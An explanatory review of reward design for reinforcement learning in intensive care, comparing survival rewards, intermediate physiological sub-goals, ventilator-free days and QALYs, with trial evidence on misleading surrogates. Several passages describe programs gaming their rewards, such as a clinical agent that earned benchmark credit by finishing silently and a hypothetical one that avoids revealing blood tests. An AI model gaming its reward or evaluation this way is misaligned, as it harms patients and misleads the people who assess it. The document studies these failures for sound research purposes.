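# Hand-built intermediate rewards in clinical reinforcement learning, and how they bring fixed criteria back

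## Reinforcement learning for treatment decisions and the problem of late feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions. After each step, the program receives a number, called the reward, but isn't told which decision was right. It adjusts its choices to increase the total reward. A person has to write the rule that produces these numbers, called the reward function, and that rule defines what counts as success.

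Medical researchers use reinforcement learning to derive treatment rules from hospital records, such as how much of a drug to give, how to set a ventilator, and when to take a patient off it. Intensive care suits the method because staff there measure patients often and record what they do. In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, Liu, See and colleagues (2020) found 21 such studies from 2010 to 2019, 17 of them from the last three years.

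The most important outcome in these studies is usually survival, which is known only late and once per patient. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards along the way, such as for normal blood pressure or a falling organ failure score. Some of these sub-goals come from the same written procedures that the learned treatment rule was supposed to improve on.

### One ventilated patient, step by step

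In *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021) describe an 82-year-old man in a cardiac surgery recovery unit who needed a ventilator because fluid had collected around his lungs. Their system, VentAI, learned from records like his, and his case illustrates each term of the method.

Every four hours, for 72 hours, VentAI takes in 44 items about the patient, including vital signs, laboratory values and demographic details, and assigns the patient's condition to one of 650 groups of similar conditions. That group is the *state*. The *action* is a choice of three ventilator settings: the volume of air in each breath relative to ideal body weight (tidal volume), the pressure that remains in the lungs at the end of a breath (PEEP), and the fraction of oxygen in the air. Each setting is divided into seven ranges, which makes 343 possible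 actions. The *reward* is zero until the end of the record, when it is +100 if the patient survives the following 90 days and −100 if the patient dies.

A *discount factor*, written γ and set between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from a given moment on, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

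A reward of 100 at the eighteenth step counts for about 84 at the first step when γ = 0.99, but for less than 1 when γ = 0.75. The choice of γ alone can therefore leave a distant outcome with almost no influence on early decisions.

A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action. The *Q-value* of an action in a state, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the patient receives action a in state s and the policy chooses every later action. A program that has the Q-values of the best policy only needs to pick the action with the highest Q-value in the patient's current state.

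To find those values, the program starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects them one recorded step at a time. Each step consists of a state s, an action a, a reward r and the next state s′. Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, give the correction, known as a Bellman update, in essentially this form:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

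The update moves the old estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The learning rate α sets what fraction of the way it moves.

### Learning from records alone

In a game or simulator, a program can try a poor move, lose, and learn from the loss, but doctors cannot let a program try random ventilator settings on a patient. Learning in this field is therefore almost always offline, meaning the program learns from past records and does not treat anyone while it learns. The records show what followed from the treatments clinicians chose, but they contain no evidence about treatments that nobody tried.

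The same restriction applies to evaluating the finished policy. Off-policy evaluation uses records of patients whom clinicians treated to estimate the average return those patients would have had under the learned policy. The estimate becomes less reliable the further the policy departs from what clinicians did.

### Eighteen decisions and one outcome

A 72-hour record in four-hour steps holds 18 decisions. The man in the example died within 90 days, so his record contains 17 zeros and a −100. If a well-judged increase in oxygen at hour 8 prolonged his life and too large a tidal volume at hour 28 injured his lungs, the reward does not distinguish between the two choices. Similarly, harmful decisions in a survivor's record share credit for the +100. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

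The Bellman update does carry the outcome backwards, but slowly. When the program first runs through a record from beginning to end, only the Q-value of the last decision changes; the next run reaches the decision before it, and so on. More computing time allows more runs, but it doesn't add patients. Peine and colleagues had 11,943 episodes of ventilation from MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital. At 18 decisions each, that is at most 214,974 decisions, fewer than the 222,950 pairs of 650 states and 343 actions that could each have a Q-value. Mortality at 90 days was 15.8%, so the program had fewer than 2,000 deaths from which to learn what to avoid. Clinicians use only some of the possible combinations, which makes the task smaller but leaves the remaining pairs with no evidence.

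Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, list the drawbacks of a reward that comes only at the end. The program needs more records, credit is harder to assign, and off-policy estimates vary more from sample to sample. The advantage they give is simplicity, because a designer has fewer ways to misspecify a reward for survival.

### The AI Clinician

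The best-known system built on that simple reward is the AI Clinician, for sepsis, a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained it to recommend doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It uses 750 states, 25 actions (five dose levels of each treatment), a discount factor of 0.99, and a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days or −100 if not. On a second database, which recorded only deaths in hospital, the learned policy had a median value of 84.5, estimated by off-policy evaluation, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians.

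Some critics of the system objected to its reward. Jeter and colleagues argued that a treatment policy for sepsis should attend to low blood pressure, for which the recommended target was 65 mmHg. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed that avoiding low blood pressure matters but declined to add a reward for it. They replied that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and that patients probably need individual targets that change over time. They also cited trials in which efforts to improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation resulted in worse long-term survival, and noted that experienced clinicians often warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good". They said the system was nowhere near ready to recommend doses directly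 to patients.

Most later designers added intermediate rewards, and they justified this in good part by the needs of the algorithm. They followed a pattern set before the AI Clinician by *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017). It gave +15 for survival in intensive care or −15 for death, and smaller amounts at every step based on the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 24, and on lactate, a substance in the blood that tends to rise in sepsis. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) kept the AI Clinician's 90-day outcome but added these SOFA and lactate rewards, with the stated aim of stabilising training. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) uses the same formula with the same constants, so a reward that one group tuned in 2017 is now close to standard.

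In *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022) tested how much an intermediate reward helps. They trained their system, DeepVent, once on 90-day survival alone and once with an added reward for improvement in a modified APACHE II score, which measures how far a patient's vital signs and laboratory values are from the healthy range. They estimated the value of both policies on survival alone, on a scale from −1 to +1. The physicians scored 0.502, DeepVent without the added reward 0.729, and DeepVent with it 0.743. By this estimate, the added reward helped, but DeepVent achieved nearly all of its advantage over the physicians without it.

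Critics also object that mortality leaves out things patients and hospitals care about. Riachi and colleagues point out that a reward with only two values cannot reflect a preference for shorter stays or lower costs. In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced mortality with ventilator-free days and a set of physiological targets, which they consider a more meaningful objective.

### Rewarding a state, a change or an action

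Reward shaping means adding intermediate rewards to make learning easier. Perera, Habib and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prediction*, describe combining short-term and long-term rewards as the usual way to handle delayed feedback in healthcare. Only one form of shaping, potential-based shaping, is guaranteed in general to leave the best policy unchanged. With other forms, the designer's choice of what to reward can change what the program learns to do. The designer can reward a patient's state, a change in that state, or the clinician's action.

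With a reward for a state, the program receives a reward whenever the patient is in a condition that the designer approves of. *medDreamer* (2025) rewards ventilation that keeps oxygen saturation and mean blood pressure within clinically acceptable ranges. Someone has to set the limits of those ranges, and the same limits apply to every patient, so the reward contains a fixed criterion. If the 82-year-old's blood pressure stayed in range for all 18 steps, the program would receive the reward 18 times, even if his pressure had never been in danger.

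A reward for change is positive when the patient improves and negative when he gets worse. Kondrup and colleagues chose this form to follow the patient's course over time and not simply how well he was doing. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives equal weight to falls in the APACHE II severity score and falls in driving pressure, the pressure that inflates the lungs with each breath. Without discounting, a score that rises by three points and then falls by three adds nothing to the total reward, so the program does not keep collecting reward for a patient who merely stays in range. Rewarding a fall in a severity score still relies on thresholds, because the score is built from judgements about which values are normal.

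A reward for an action depends on what the clinician or the program does, regardless of what happens to the patient next. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* combines SOFA and lactate terms with a reward of 15 for survival and a penalty of 10 for violating sepsis guidelines. The penalty applies the guideline directly to the treatment, so the program will learn to recommend a departure from it only if the expected gain is large.

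Reward functions often mix these forms. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) penalises both a high SOFA score and a rise in it. The mixture can also be hidden in a single measurement. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the cardiovascular part of SOFA depends on the vasopressor dose. Starting the drug can therefore raise a patient's score, so a reward that appears to concern organ failure partly penalises a prescription. Kondrup and colleagues saw a similar problem in APACHE II and removed inspired oxygen and breathing rate from the score. Otherwise, the program might have learned to choose a "normal" oxygen setting for patients who needed more.

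### Protocols and the promise of individual treatment

A protocol is a written procedure that tells clinicians what to do when a patient meets given criteria. Ventilation protocols, for example, limit tidal volume to about 6 millilitres per kilogram of ideal body weight, a limit that Peine and colleagues regard as well supported by evidence. Protocols make care consistent and help hospitals apply the results of trials. Their weakness is that patients who meet the same criteria get the same treatment. Liu and colleagues observe that protocols may ignore combinations of illnesses, that many intensive care patients are too sick to enter trials, and that only 9% of treatment recommendations in intensive care rest on randomised trials. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that patients with sepsis respond very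 differently to treatment and that there is no universally agreed treatment.

Researchers offered the learned policy as a remedy. Like a protocol, it maps conditions to treatments, but it can distinguish hundreds of conditions and weigh dozens of measurements. The 82-year-old's clinicians changed his ventilator settings 5 times in 72 hours; VentAI would have changed them 25 times. Peine and colleagues report a return of +98 for VentAI's treatment, compared with −100 for his actual treatment, which ended in his death. Taken literally, +98 means he would almost certainly have survived under VentAI's settings, but he never received them, and Peine and colleagues warn against reading exact mortality risks from such returns. The case illustrates individual treatment but does not show that VentAI would have saved him.

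The overall pattern of VentAI's choices is more informative. It chose tidal volumes between 5 and 7.5 millilitres per kilogram about three times as often as clinicians did, which is closer to the protocols. Its reward was based only on survival, with no threshold for tidal volume, so the agreement gives the protocols some independent support. That support is imperfect because Peine and colleagues set the boundaries between the seven ranges of each setting with reference to a published ventilation protocol, but the program could still have chosen other ranges.

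If the designers had rewarded tidal volumes under a protocol's limit, the same agreement would not have been evidence, because they would have built it in themselves. Some designers have done this. Liu and colleagues report that one of the early systems for taking patients off the ventilator based its reward design on a hospital's existing protocol. Such a program can still learn which treatments bring a given patient to the protocol's targets, and how soon. It is much less likely to discover that the targets are wrong for that patient, although that possibility was a main reason for looking beyond protocols.

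## Choosing the final outcome to reward

A designer who keeps protocol thresholds out of the reward still has to decide what the learned policy should achieve. Clinicians can pursue several aims at once and revise them as a patient's condition changes, but the program needs a single number, calculated by a rule the designer fixes before training. Riachi and colleagues show how much such a rule can leave out. If a designer rewards a two-legged robot only for moving forward, it may learn to crawl instead of walk, because crawling is more stable. In their medical example, a program that also chose which tests to order might avoid blood tests that could reveal a worsening infection, because bad results would lower its reward.

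Scoring rules for clinical software can fail in the same way. In *World Feedback for Clinical Agents*, Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues examined MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which programs carry out clinical protocols, such as checking a laboratory value and placing an order. A program could earn credit, up to a ceiling of 41.7%, by finishing silently, so inaction became the dominant strategy in training.

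*Reward the Reward Designer*, a 2025 workshop position paper by Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup, calls reward engineering the bottleneck for reinforcement learning on clinical records. Games come with a score, but in healthcare someone has to design, validate and interpret the reward. Basu and Precup had both worked on DeepVent. The paper draws practical guidelines from case studies and asks the field to benchmark and publish reward designs as research contributions in their own right. In *Position*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) similarly complain that researchers formulate treatment problems in very different ways and evaluate the results with inconsistent measures. When two groups reward different outcomes, a higher score for one policy doesn't show that it treats patients better.

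### Death in intensive care or death within 90 days

Even when the outcome is death, a designer has to choose when to stop counting. The AI Clinician, VentAI and DeepVent all use deaths within 90 days. In *MEDR*, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) present a method in which language models write the reward. They also test a reward for survival alone, which counts only deaths before discharge from intensive care. They argue that a program should be judged only on outcomes within its control. If it loses 100 points because a patient died 60 days after discharge, it may wrongly learn that stabilising and discharging patients is a poor strategy, and become too conservative.

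The argument for rewarding 90-day survival is that patients want to go on living, not just leave intensive care alive. Treatment can also cause harm that kills patients later. Suppose two more days of ventilation would raise a patient's risk of dying in intensive care from 2% to 3% but lower the risk of dying within 90 days from 20% to 10%. If survival earns +100 and death −100, rewarding survival in intensive care favours the shorter course (an expected reward of 96 versus 94), while rewarding 90-day survival favours the longer one (80 versus 60).

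Over 90 days, some patients die of causes unrelated to their treatment in intensive care. Those deaths add noise, which is a serious problem in datasets with as few deaths as VentAI's. But they don't consistently make one treatment look better than another, and more records would reduce the noise. A reward that stops at discharge misses every death that treatment causes afterwards, however many records the program has. The lesson that Xu and colleagues fear would be false if the later death were unrelated to the discharge, but correct if the patient left too early. In any case, none of their three tasks lets the program discharge anyone, since it chooses only fluids and vasopressors, ventilator settings, or the intensity of dialysis.

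Xu and colleagues also object to training on survival, whatever the time window. A robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite excellent care, which can lead to what they call superstitious learning. In their sepsis test, the policy trained on survival alone matched the clinician's action in 25.4% of surviving patients' time steps, compared with 27.5% for a policy trained on SOFA scores. The gap is small, and agreement with clinicians is a weak measure for a policy that should improve on them. The off-policy estimates differ much more, at −45 and −13, but Xu and colleagues calculated them using a reward generated by a language model, so they don't measure survival directly. Neither result tests the choice of time window, because no policy in the comparison was trained on 90-day deaths.

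Sometimes the data settle the matter, as they did for the AI Clinician's second database, which had no deaths after hospital discharge to count.

### Length of stay

Patients and hospitals both prefer shorter stays, all else being equal, but length of stay doesn't work as a reward on its own because death also ends a stay. A patient who died on day 2 would score better than one who recovered by day 10. Even if only survivors are counted, length of stay can reward premature discharge, as Zhao (2026) points out in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, a survey of the evidence a learned policy needs before clinicians can trust it. A patient who goes home two days early and returns a week later counts as a success unless the designer links the two admissions.

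A program can more easily exploit a reward for earlier discharge or shorter ventilation if its actions directly control that outcome. A program that doses vasopressors can bring discharge forward only by changing the patient's condition, but one that decides when to remove a breathing tube can end ventilation whether or not the patient is ready.

The discount factor can also introduce a preference about length of stay, even when the reward depends only on survival. With hourly steps and γ = 0.99, a final +100 for survival is worth 30 at the start of a five-day record but only 9 at the start of a ten-day record. A final −100 for death likewise shrinks to −30 and −9. The program therefore scores higher by speeding up recovery, but also by postponing a death that it cannot prevent.

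### Ventilator-free days and IntelliLung

Several large ventilation trials have used ventilator-free days as their main outcome. These are the days, usually out of the first 28 or 30, on which a patient is alive and off the ventilator. A survivor who needed the ventilator for 6 of 28 days scores 22. By a common convention, a patient who dies within the period scores zero.

Yousuf and colleagues built the reward for IntelliLung around this measure. They argue that mortality depends on the underlying disease and on other illnesses, whereas ventilator-free days have a direct link to the quality of ventilator settings. Long ventilation raises the risk of lung injury, infection and a weakened diaphragm, so patients may benefit from coming off sooner even if no more of them survive. Their records cover 12,572 patients in the United States and Europe and about 1.25 million hours of ventilation.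 For each hour, the reward is

$$r = r_{\text{range}} - 1 + w\,\frac{\text{VFD}}{T}$$

The first term is the weighted share of seven measurements, including blood pH and oxygen saturation, that lie in ranges the project's clinicians judged safe. It cannot exceed 1, so the −1 stops the program from gaining reward by keeping a stable patient on the ventilator. VFD is the number of ventilator-free days for the whole episode, T is the length of the period (28 or 30 days), and w sets how much those days count.

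Yousuf and colleagues depart from the convention about deaths by counting the days between a patient coming off the ventilator and dying, to separate these patients from those who die on the ventilator. They treat patients who go back on the ventilator similarly. Under this scoring, a death can rank above a survival. Over a 28-day period, a patient who comes off on day 5 and dies on day 20 scores 15, while a survivor who needed 14 days of ventilation scores 14. Scoring every death as zero prevents this, but then a survivor who is still on the ventilator on day 28 scores the same as a patient who died on day 2.

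Another unusual choice is to give the ventilator-free term every hour. When Yousuf and colleagues gave it only at the end, a high weight outweighed the safe ranges, and a low weight had little influence on early decisions. They say that giving it hourly doesn't encourage long episodes, because the term shrinks to zero as ventilation approaches the full period. That argument is incomplete for the term alone, because an episode of *n* days receives 24*n* rewards, each proportional to 28 − *n*, and the product *n*(28 − *n*) rises until day 14. Discounting at 0.99 an hour moves the peak to between seven and eight days, so the −1 has to offset the remaining incentive to prolong shorter episodes. The clinicians' estimated return of −8.83 suggests that it usually did, since mostly positive hourly rewards would have produced a positive return.

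Yousuf and colleagues compared the Q-values from the new reward with those from a reward of ±100 for survival. Q-values were higher in episodes where patients stayed within the safe ranges when the new reward was used (a correlation of 0.37), but not when the survival reward was used (−0.04). This mainly confirms that training worked, because the safe ranges were part of the new reward. The two rewards hardly differed on the primary objective, shorter ventilation, with correlations between Q-values and episode length of −0.33 and −0.31. Discounting could explain why shorter episodes had higher Q-values even with the survival reward.

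Ventilator-free days may also suit some datasets better than others. Xu and colleagues considered an existing reward based on this measure for their 2,168 ventilated patients, but found that it gave too little feedback for efficient training and used a different one.

### Two policies in opposite order

Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), a measure from health economics, reflect how survivors live afterwards, which ventilator-free days don't. They weight each year of life by the person's health, with 1 for full health and 0 for death. Researchers usually get the weights by asking people to value different conditions. Intensive care databases rarely contain the follow-up data needed to calculate QALYs, which may be one reason learned treatment policies seldom use them.

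Their absence matters when survival is equal. Imagine that two policies each treat 100 similar patients on ventilators, and that under both, 20 patients die within days and 80 live for at least a year. Under policy A, survivors come off the ventilator after 6 days, but 30 of them have a lasting disability. Under policy B, they come off after 10 days, and 15 have the disability. If a year with the disability has a weight of 0.6, the averages per patient are:

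| Reward | Policy A | Policy B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| +100 for survival, −100 for death | 60 | 60 | neither |
| Ventilator-free days out of 28 | 17.6 | 14.4 | A |
| QALYs in the first year | 0.68 | 0.74 | B |

More data would not settle the disagreement, because the example already assumes complete knowledge of what happens to every patient. A designer might combine the measures by adding the share of ventilator-free days to *k* times the QALYs. Policy A then scores higher if *k* is below about 1.9, and policy B if it is above. Zhao argues that the weights in a composite reward make optimisation possible but embed judgements about timing, severity and trade-offs. Here, choosing *k* means deciding how much disability is worth accepting for earlier release from the ventilator.

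Zhao wants researchers to make sensitivity to the reward's definition a primary analysis. If small changes to the definition produce qualitatively different policies, the researchers have found a problem with the specification and can't yet say which policy is best. Xu and colleagues also warn that small changes in weights can alter a policy profoundly. *Reward Function Formulation for Reinforcement Learning Model*, an appendix to a ventilator study, describes one such check, with six weights on the intermediate reward, from 0.25 to 8.

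The quality weights in QALYs depend on whom researchers ask, because people who live with a disability often rate their lives higher than healthy people expect. Critics also object that QALYs value the survival of disabled people less. In decisions about a single patient, that objection matters only under some rewards. If no treatment will change the patient's disability, the weight reduces the value of every option by the same factor, so the best option stays the same unless the reward also subtracts a cost. For example, a treatment that adds a tenth of a year is worth 0.1 to a patient in full health and 0.06 to a patient whose disability has a weight of 0.6. If the designer sets the treatment's cost at 0.08, the program will recommend it only for the patient in full health.

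### Refusal of treatment and comfort care

Some patients refuse a ventilator, or ask clinicians to stop life support and concentrate on relieving pain. If they then die, a survival reward counts the death as a complete failure. Unless the state includes the patient's wishes, the program cannot distinguish these cases from neglect, because both records show reduced treatment followed by death. Designers can leave such patients out of the training data, which removes the misleading examples but doesn't teach the policy when to stop treatment.

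A penalty for overriding a refusal would not be safe either. Suppose the designer subtracts 100 for ventilating a patient who has refused, and ventilation would raise the chance of survival from 20% to 80%. The expected survival reward rises by 120, from −60 to +60, which exceeds the penalty, so the program recommends the ventilator. Zhao warns against expressing hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards because the program can accept the penalty in exchange for a larger gain. A refusal should be handled outside the reward, by limiting the actions the program may choose.

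Many wishes are conditional, though. A patient might accept a week on a ventilator but not three months, or accept it only with a good chance of living independently afterwards. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair et al., 2025) describes a method that might capture such preferences, although it was not designed for intensive care. A language model guides each person through a dialogue about examples of a program's behaviour, and a second model uses the dialogue to score new behaviour for that person. In studies with 30 participants, this was 9–12% more accurate than a version without the reflective dialogue. Many ventilated patients are sedated, so they would have to complete the dialogue before becoming ill, or relatives would have to answer for them.

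### Who decides

Yousuf and colleagues set IntelliLung's objectives together with clinicians, who know better than programmers what prolonged ventilation does to a patient. But clinicians can't tell from that expertise whether a particular patient would prefer policy A or policy B. Hospitals and insurers have interests too, and Yousuf and colleagues mention lower costs as one possible benefit of shorter ventilation. If the designer chooses one value of *k* for everyone, the reward applies the same priorities to every patient, which is a fixed criterion even if the reward contains no blood pressure or oxygen threshold.

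Zhao asks researchers to record who chose the objective, whose outcomes count and which safety rules must never be broken. Interconnects' *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* proposes a similar document, the Reward Report, which would set out the risks an automated decision system poses to society. Patients and hospitals can use such records to challenge a choice that would otherwise go unnoticed in the code, but the records don't give anyone the authority to make that choice. In Zhao's view, learning the reward from people's stated preferences doesn't remove the value judgement either.

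Data can at least narrow the choice of reward. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez, in *Defining admissible rewards for high-confidence policy evaluation in batch reinforcement learning*, look for reward functions whose policies do not perform too differently from past practice and can be evaluated confidently from existing records. But two rewards could both pass if their policies stayed close enough to what clinicians already do. If one policy led to four fewer days on a ventilator and the other to half as many survivors with a disability, someone would still have to choose between them.

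## Choosing sub-goals that track the final outcome

If the final outcome is 90-day survival, a designer can add rewards for improving intermediate measurements. The program will use these rewards to choose treatments, so when the treatments it controls improve a measurement, they must also improve survival. Measurements that differ between patients who live and patients who die are obvious candidates, but that difference only makes them useful for predicting death. For example, survivors of sepsis tend to have higher blood pressure and lower lactate, but this doesn't establish that treatments that improve these measurements also improve survival. Medical researchers call a measurement that stands in for the final outcome a surrogate, and several plausible surrogates have failed this test in large trials.

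### Why correlation with survival is not enough

Severe illness lowers blood pressure, and it also kills in other ways, such as through kidney failure. Hospital records would therefore link low pressure with death even if pressure itself did not affect survival. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, a commentary from the Society of Critical Care Medicine, attributes outcomes mainly to the severity of shock, as shown by rising lactate and a growing need for vasopressors. Correcting a sign of severity helps only if the sign itself does harm or the treatment also acts on its cause.

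Even a measurement that does affect survival can make a bad sub-goal, because treatments have more than one effect. Suppose a drug raises the measurement by *a*, each unit of the measurement adds *b* to the patient's chance of survival, and the drug changes that chance by *c* through all other routes. If the effects simply add up, the total change in the chance of survival is

$$\Delta = ab + c$$

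A reward for improving a measurement reflects only the part of a treatment's effect that works through that measurement. Suppose a drug raises mean blood pressure by 10 mmHg, and each mmHg adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance of survival. The higher pressure then adds 4 points. If the drug also reduces the amount of blood the heart pumps, and this lowers the chance of survival by 10 points, the patient's overall chance of survival falls by 6 points while the reward goes up.

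A second drug might raise pressure by only 6 mmHg but have no other effects, and so improve survival by 2.4 points. A program rewarded for raising pressure would still choose the first drug. The sub-goal therefore has to rank the available treatments in the same order as the final outcome does, for the kind of patient being treated. A sub-goal that moves with survival most of the time can still fail this test. The same measurement could pass when the program controls fluids and fail when it controls vasopressors.

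### Trials in which a plausible sub-goal misled

Randomised trials can test a sub-goal because chance decides who receives which treatment, so the sicker patients don't systematically end up in one group.

The drug 546C88 was similar to the imaginary one above. In septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, the body makes too much nitric oxide, which relaxes the blood vessels and lowers blood pressure. 546C88 blocks the enzyme that makes nitric oxide. *Administration of the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor NG-methyl-L-arginine hydrochloride (546C88)* (Bakker, Grover and colleagues, 2004) reported, from a trial of 312 patients, that infusing the drug for up to 72 hours can help resolve shock.

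*Multiple-center, randomized, placebo-controlled, double-blind study of the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor 546C88* (2004), a larger trial in the same journal issue, had survival as its main outcome. In 124 intensive care units, 797 patients received either the drug or a placebo alongside usual treatment. Clinicians adjusted the dose to keep mean blood pressure between 70 and 90 mmHg while they tried to withdraw other vasopressors. After 28 days, 59% of patients on the drug had died, compared with 49% on placebo, and the investigators stopped the trial early.

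A reward for resolving shock would have favoured 546C88. A reward for blood pressure alone might have favoured it less clearly, because clinicians could raise blood pressure in the placebo group with other drugs. The harm seems to have come through the heart and circulation. Patients on 546C88 had heart failure and high pressure in the lung arteries more often, and their cardiac output was lower. Fewer of them died of multiple organ failure, so a second reward for organ function might not have exposed the problem.

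High blood glucose is also associated with death in intensive care, and many professional organisations once recommended tight control of it. *Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock et al., 2009) reports the NICE-SUGAR trial, which tested that advice with 6,104 patients in 42 hospitals. The target was 81 to 108 mg/dL for the intensive group and 180 or less for the conventional group. Average glucose was 115 in the intensive group and 144 in the conventional group, so the treatment achieved its sub-goal of lowering glucose. But 27.5% of the intensive group died within 90 days, compared with 24.9% of the conventional group. Severe hypoglycaemia, meaning dangerously low glucose, affected 6.8% of the intensive group and 0.5% of the conventional group.

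In the NICE-SUGAR trial, more patients died under intensive glucose control than under a conventional target of 180 mg/dL or less. A reward for normal glucose would have favoured intensive control. A reward for staying at or below 180 would not have corrected this, because patients under intensive control met that target at least as easily. Clinicians following the conventional protocol also reduced insulin, and then stopped it, when glucose fell below 144, and a reward based only on the 180 target leaves out that instruction. A penalty for hypoglycaemia might help, although the trial doesn't establish that hypoglycaemia caused the extra deaths.

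In a study described in the 2020 review by Liu and colleagues, Weng and colleagues let a program choose the glucose target and rewarded it only for survival. They used records of 5,565 patients with sepsis, and the program chose among 11 glucose ranges each hour. They estimated that 90-day mortality would fall from 31% to 24.7% if doctors could keep patients in the recommended ranges. This method removes the fixed target but treats a glucose level as if it were a treatment. Patients who reach a level without help may do better than patients who need a lot of insulin to get there. In NICE-SUGAR, the intensive group received about 50 units of insulin a day, three times as much as the conventional group.

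Normal blood gases were a misleading sub-goal in ventilation. Doctors traditionally gave large breaths of 10 to 15 millilitres per kilogram, which, according to Critical Care Reviews, prioritised clearing carbon dioxide and keeping blood pH normal. The ARDS Network, a group of American hospitals, tested smaller breaths in 861 patients with acute lung injury or acute respiratory distress syndrome, in which inflamed lungs fill with fluid. *Ventilation with lower tidal volumes as compared with traditional tidal volumes* (2000) reported that 31.0% of patients died when breaths started at 6 millilitres per kilogram, compared with 39.8% when they started at 12.

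The larger breaths gave somewhat better oxygenation in the first days, so a reward for early oxygenation would have favoured the policy with more deaths. A reward for normal carbon dioxide or pH would have done the same. Current systems use similar rewards. IntelliLung rewards a safe range of blood pH, and other systems reward the P/F ratio, a measure of oxygenation.

In a trial comparing small and large ventilator breaths, a reward for lower plateau pressure (the pressure in the airways at the end of a breath in) would have favoured small breaths, the better policy. Plateau pressure averaged 25 cm of water with small breaths and 33 with large ones. Because the trial compared only these two strategies, it doesn't support rewarding ever lower pressures, which a program could achieve with breaths too small to clear carbon dioxide.

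The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), from around 1990, is perhaps the clearest case of a sub-goal that failed to track the final outcome. After a heart attack, frequent extra heartbeats are a warning sign of sudden death, and doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. The CAST investigators first tried the drugs on each patient and randomised only those whose extra beats the drugs suppressed. Among these patients, those who then took encainide or flecainide died at more than twice the rate of those on placebo. A reward for a regular rhythm would have favoured the drugs, and nearly every patient would have scored as a success at the start because the investigators had selected for suppression.

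### What sub-goals offer the program

None of these trials shows that blood pressure or glucose is irrelevant, because each tested only particular ways of changing a measurement over a particular range. A patient whose blood pressure collapses will die. A program that ignores every measurement until the patient dies or goes home has its own serious problem.

Finfer and colleagues calculated that a randomised comparison of two policies needed about 6,100 patients for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 3.8 percentage points in mortality. VentAI had about twice as many records, but no randomisation and hundreds of actions to compare. Deaths alone aren't enough to tell most of those actions apart. Blood pressure responds to a vasopressor within minutes, and the records contain many thousands of examples. A program can learn that relationship far more reliably than an action's effect on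 mortality, but raising blood pressure may not improve survival.

Clinicians also work towards sub-goals. A nurse raises a vasopressor dose in response to the current blood pressure, then uses the next few readings to judge whether the change worked. A policy trained on similar sub-goals is easier for staff to understand and check.

In *Analysis of Reward Formulation Based on Mean Arterial Pressure in Reinforcement Learning*, Drudi, Mollura and Barbieri used 20,496 intensive care stays to train one sepsis policy on 90-day mortality alone and another with an added penalty whenever mean blood pressure fell below 65 mmHg. They argue that the frequent penalty lets the program judge single actions instead of whole sequences. With the penalty, the lower confidence limit of the policy's estimated value rose from 86.01 to 88.64. In patients with low pressure, the second policy used less fluid and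 more often chose aggressive vasopressor doses. A program penalised for low pressure would probably choose high doses whether or not they help such patients, and the small gain in estimated value isn't strong evidence that they do.

### Predicted risk of death as a sub-goal

Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, tried to avoid choosing a target by hand. They used 21,189 intensive care stays and let the program choose among 30 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. The first version received +1 if the patient left hospital alive, −1 if the patient died, and nothing before that. For the second version, they trained a separate model to predict each patient's risk of death, *p*, and added a reward for every fall in that risk:

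$$r_t = p_t - p_{t+1}$$

If the predicted risk falls from 30% to 25%, the program receives 0.05. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues intended this reward to represent the short-term aims of resuscitation, when clinicians try to stabilise a patient's circulation. The risk model predicted death better than the SOFA score. Its most influential inputs were a score for consciousness and the blood levels of urea, bilirubin and lactate.

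With the added reward, the program's choices moved closer to those of clinicians. The share of clinicians' actions that it scored as significantly worse than its own choice fell from 69.9% to 64.0%, and the average amount of fluid it recommended fell from 485 to 419 millilitres per four hours. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues suggest that the new reward may resemble what clinicians are trying to achieve. That is plausible, but they don't compare the two versions on survival, so the closer agreement could equally mean that the program learned to repeat clinicians' mistakes.

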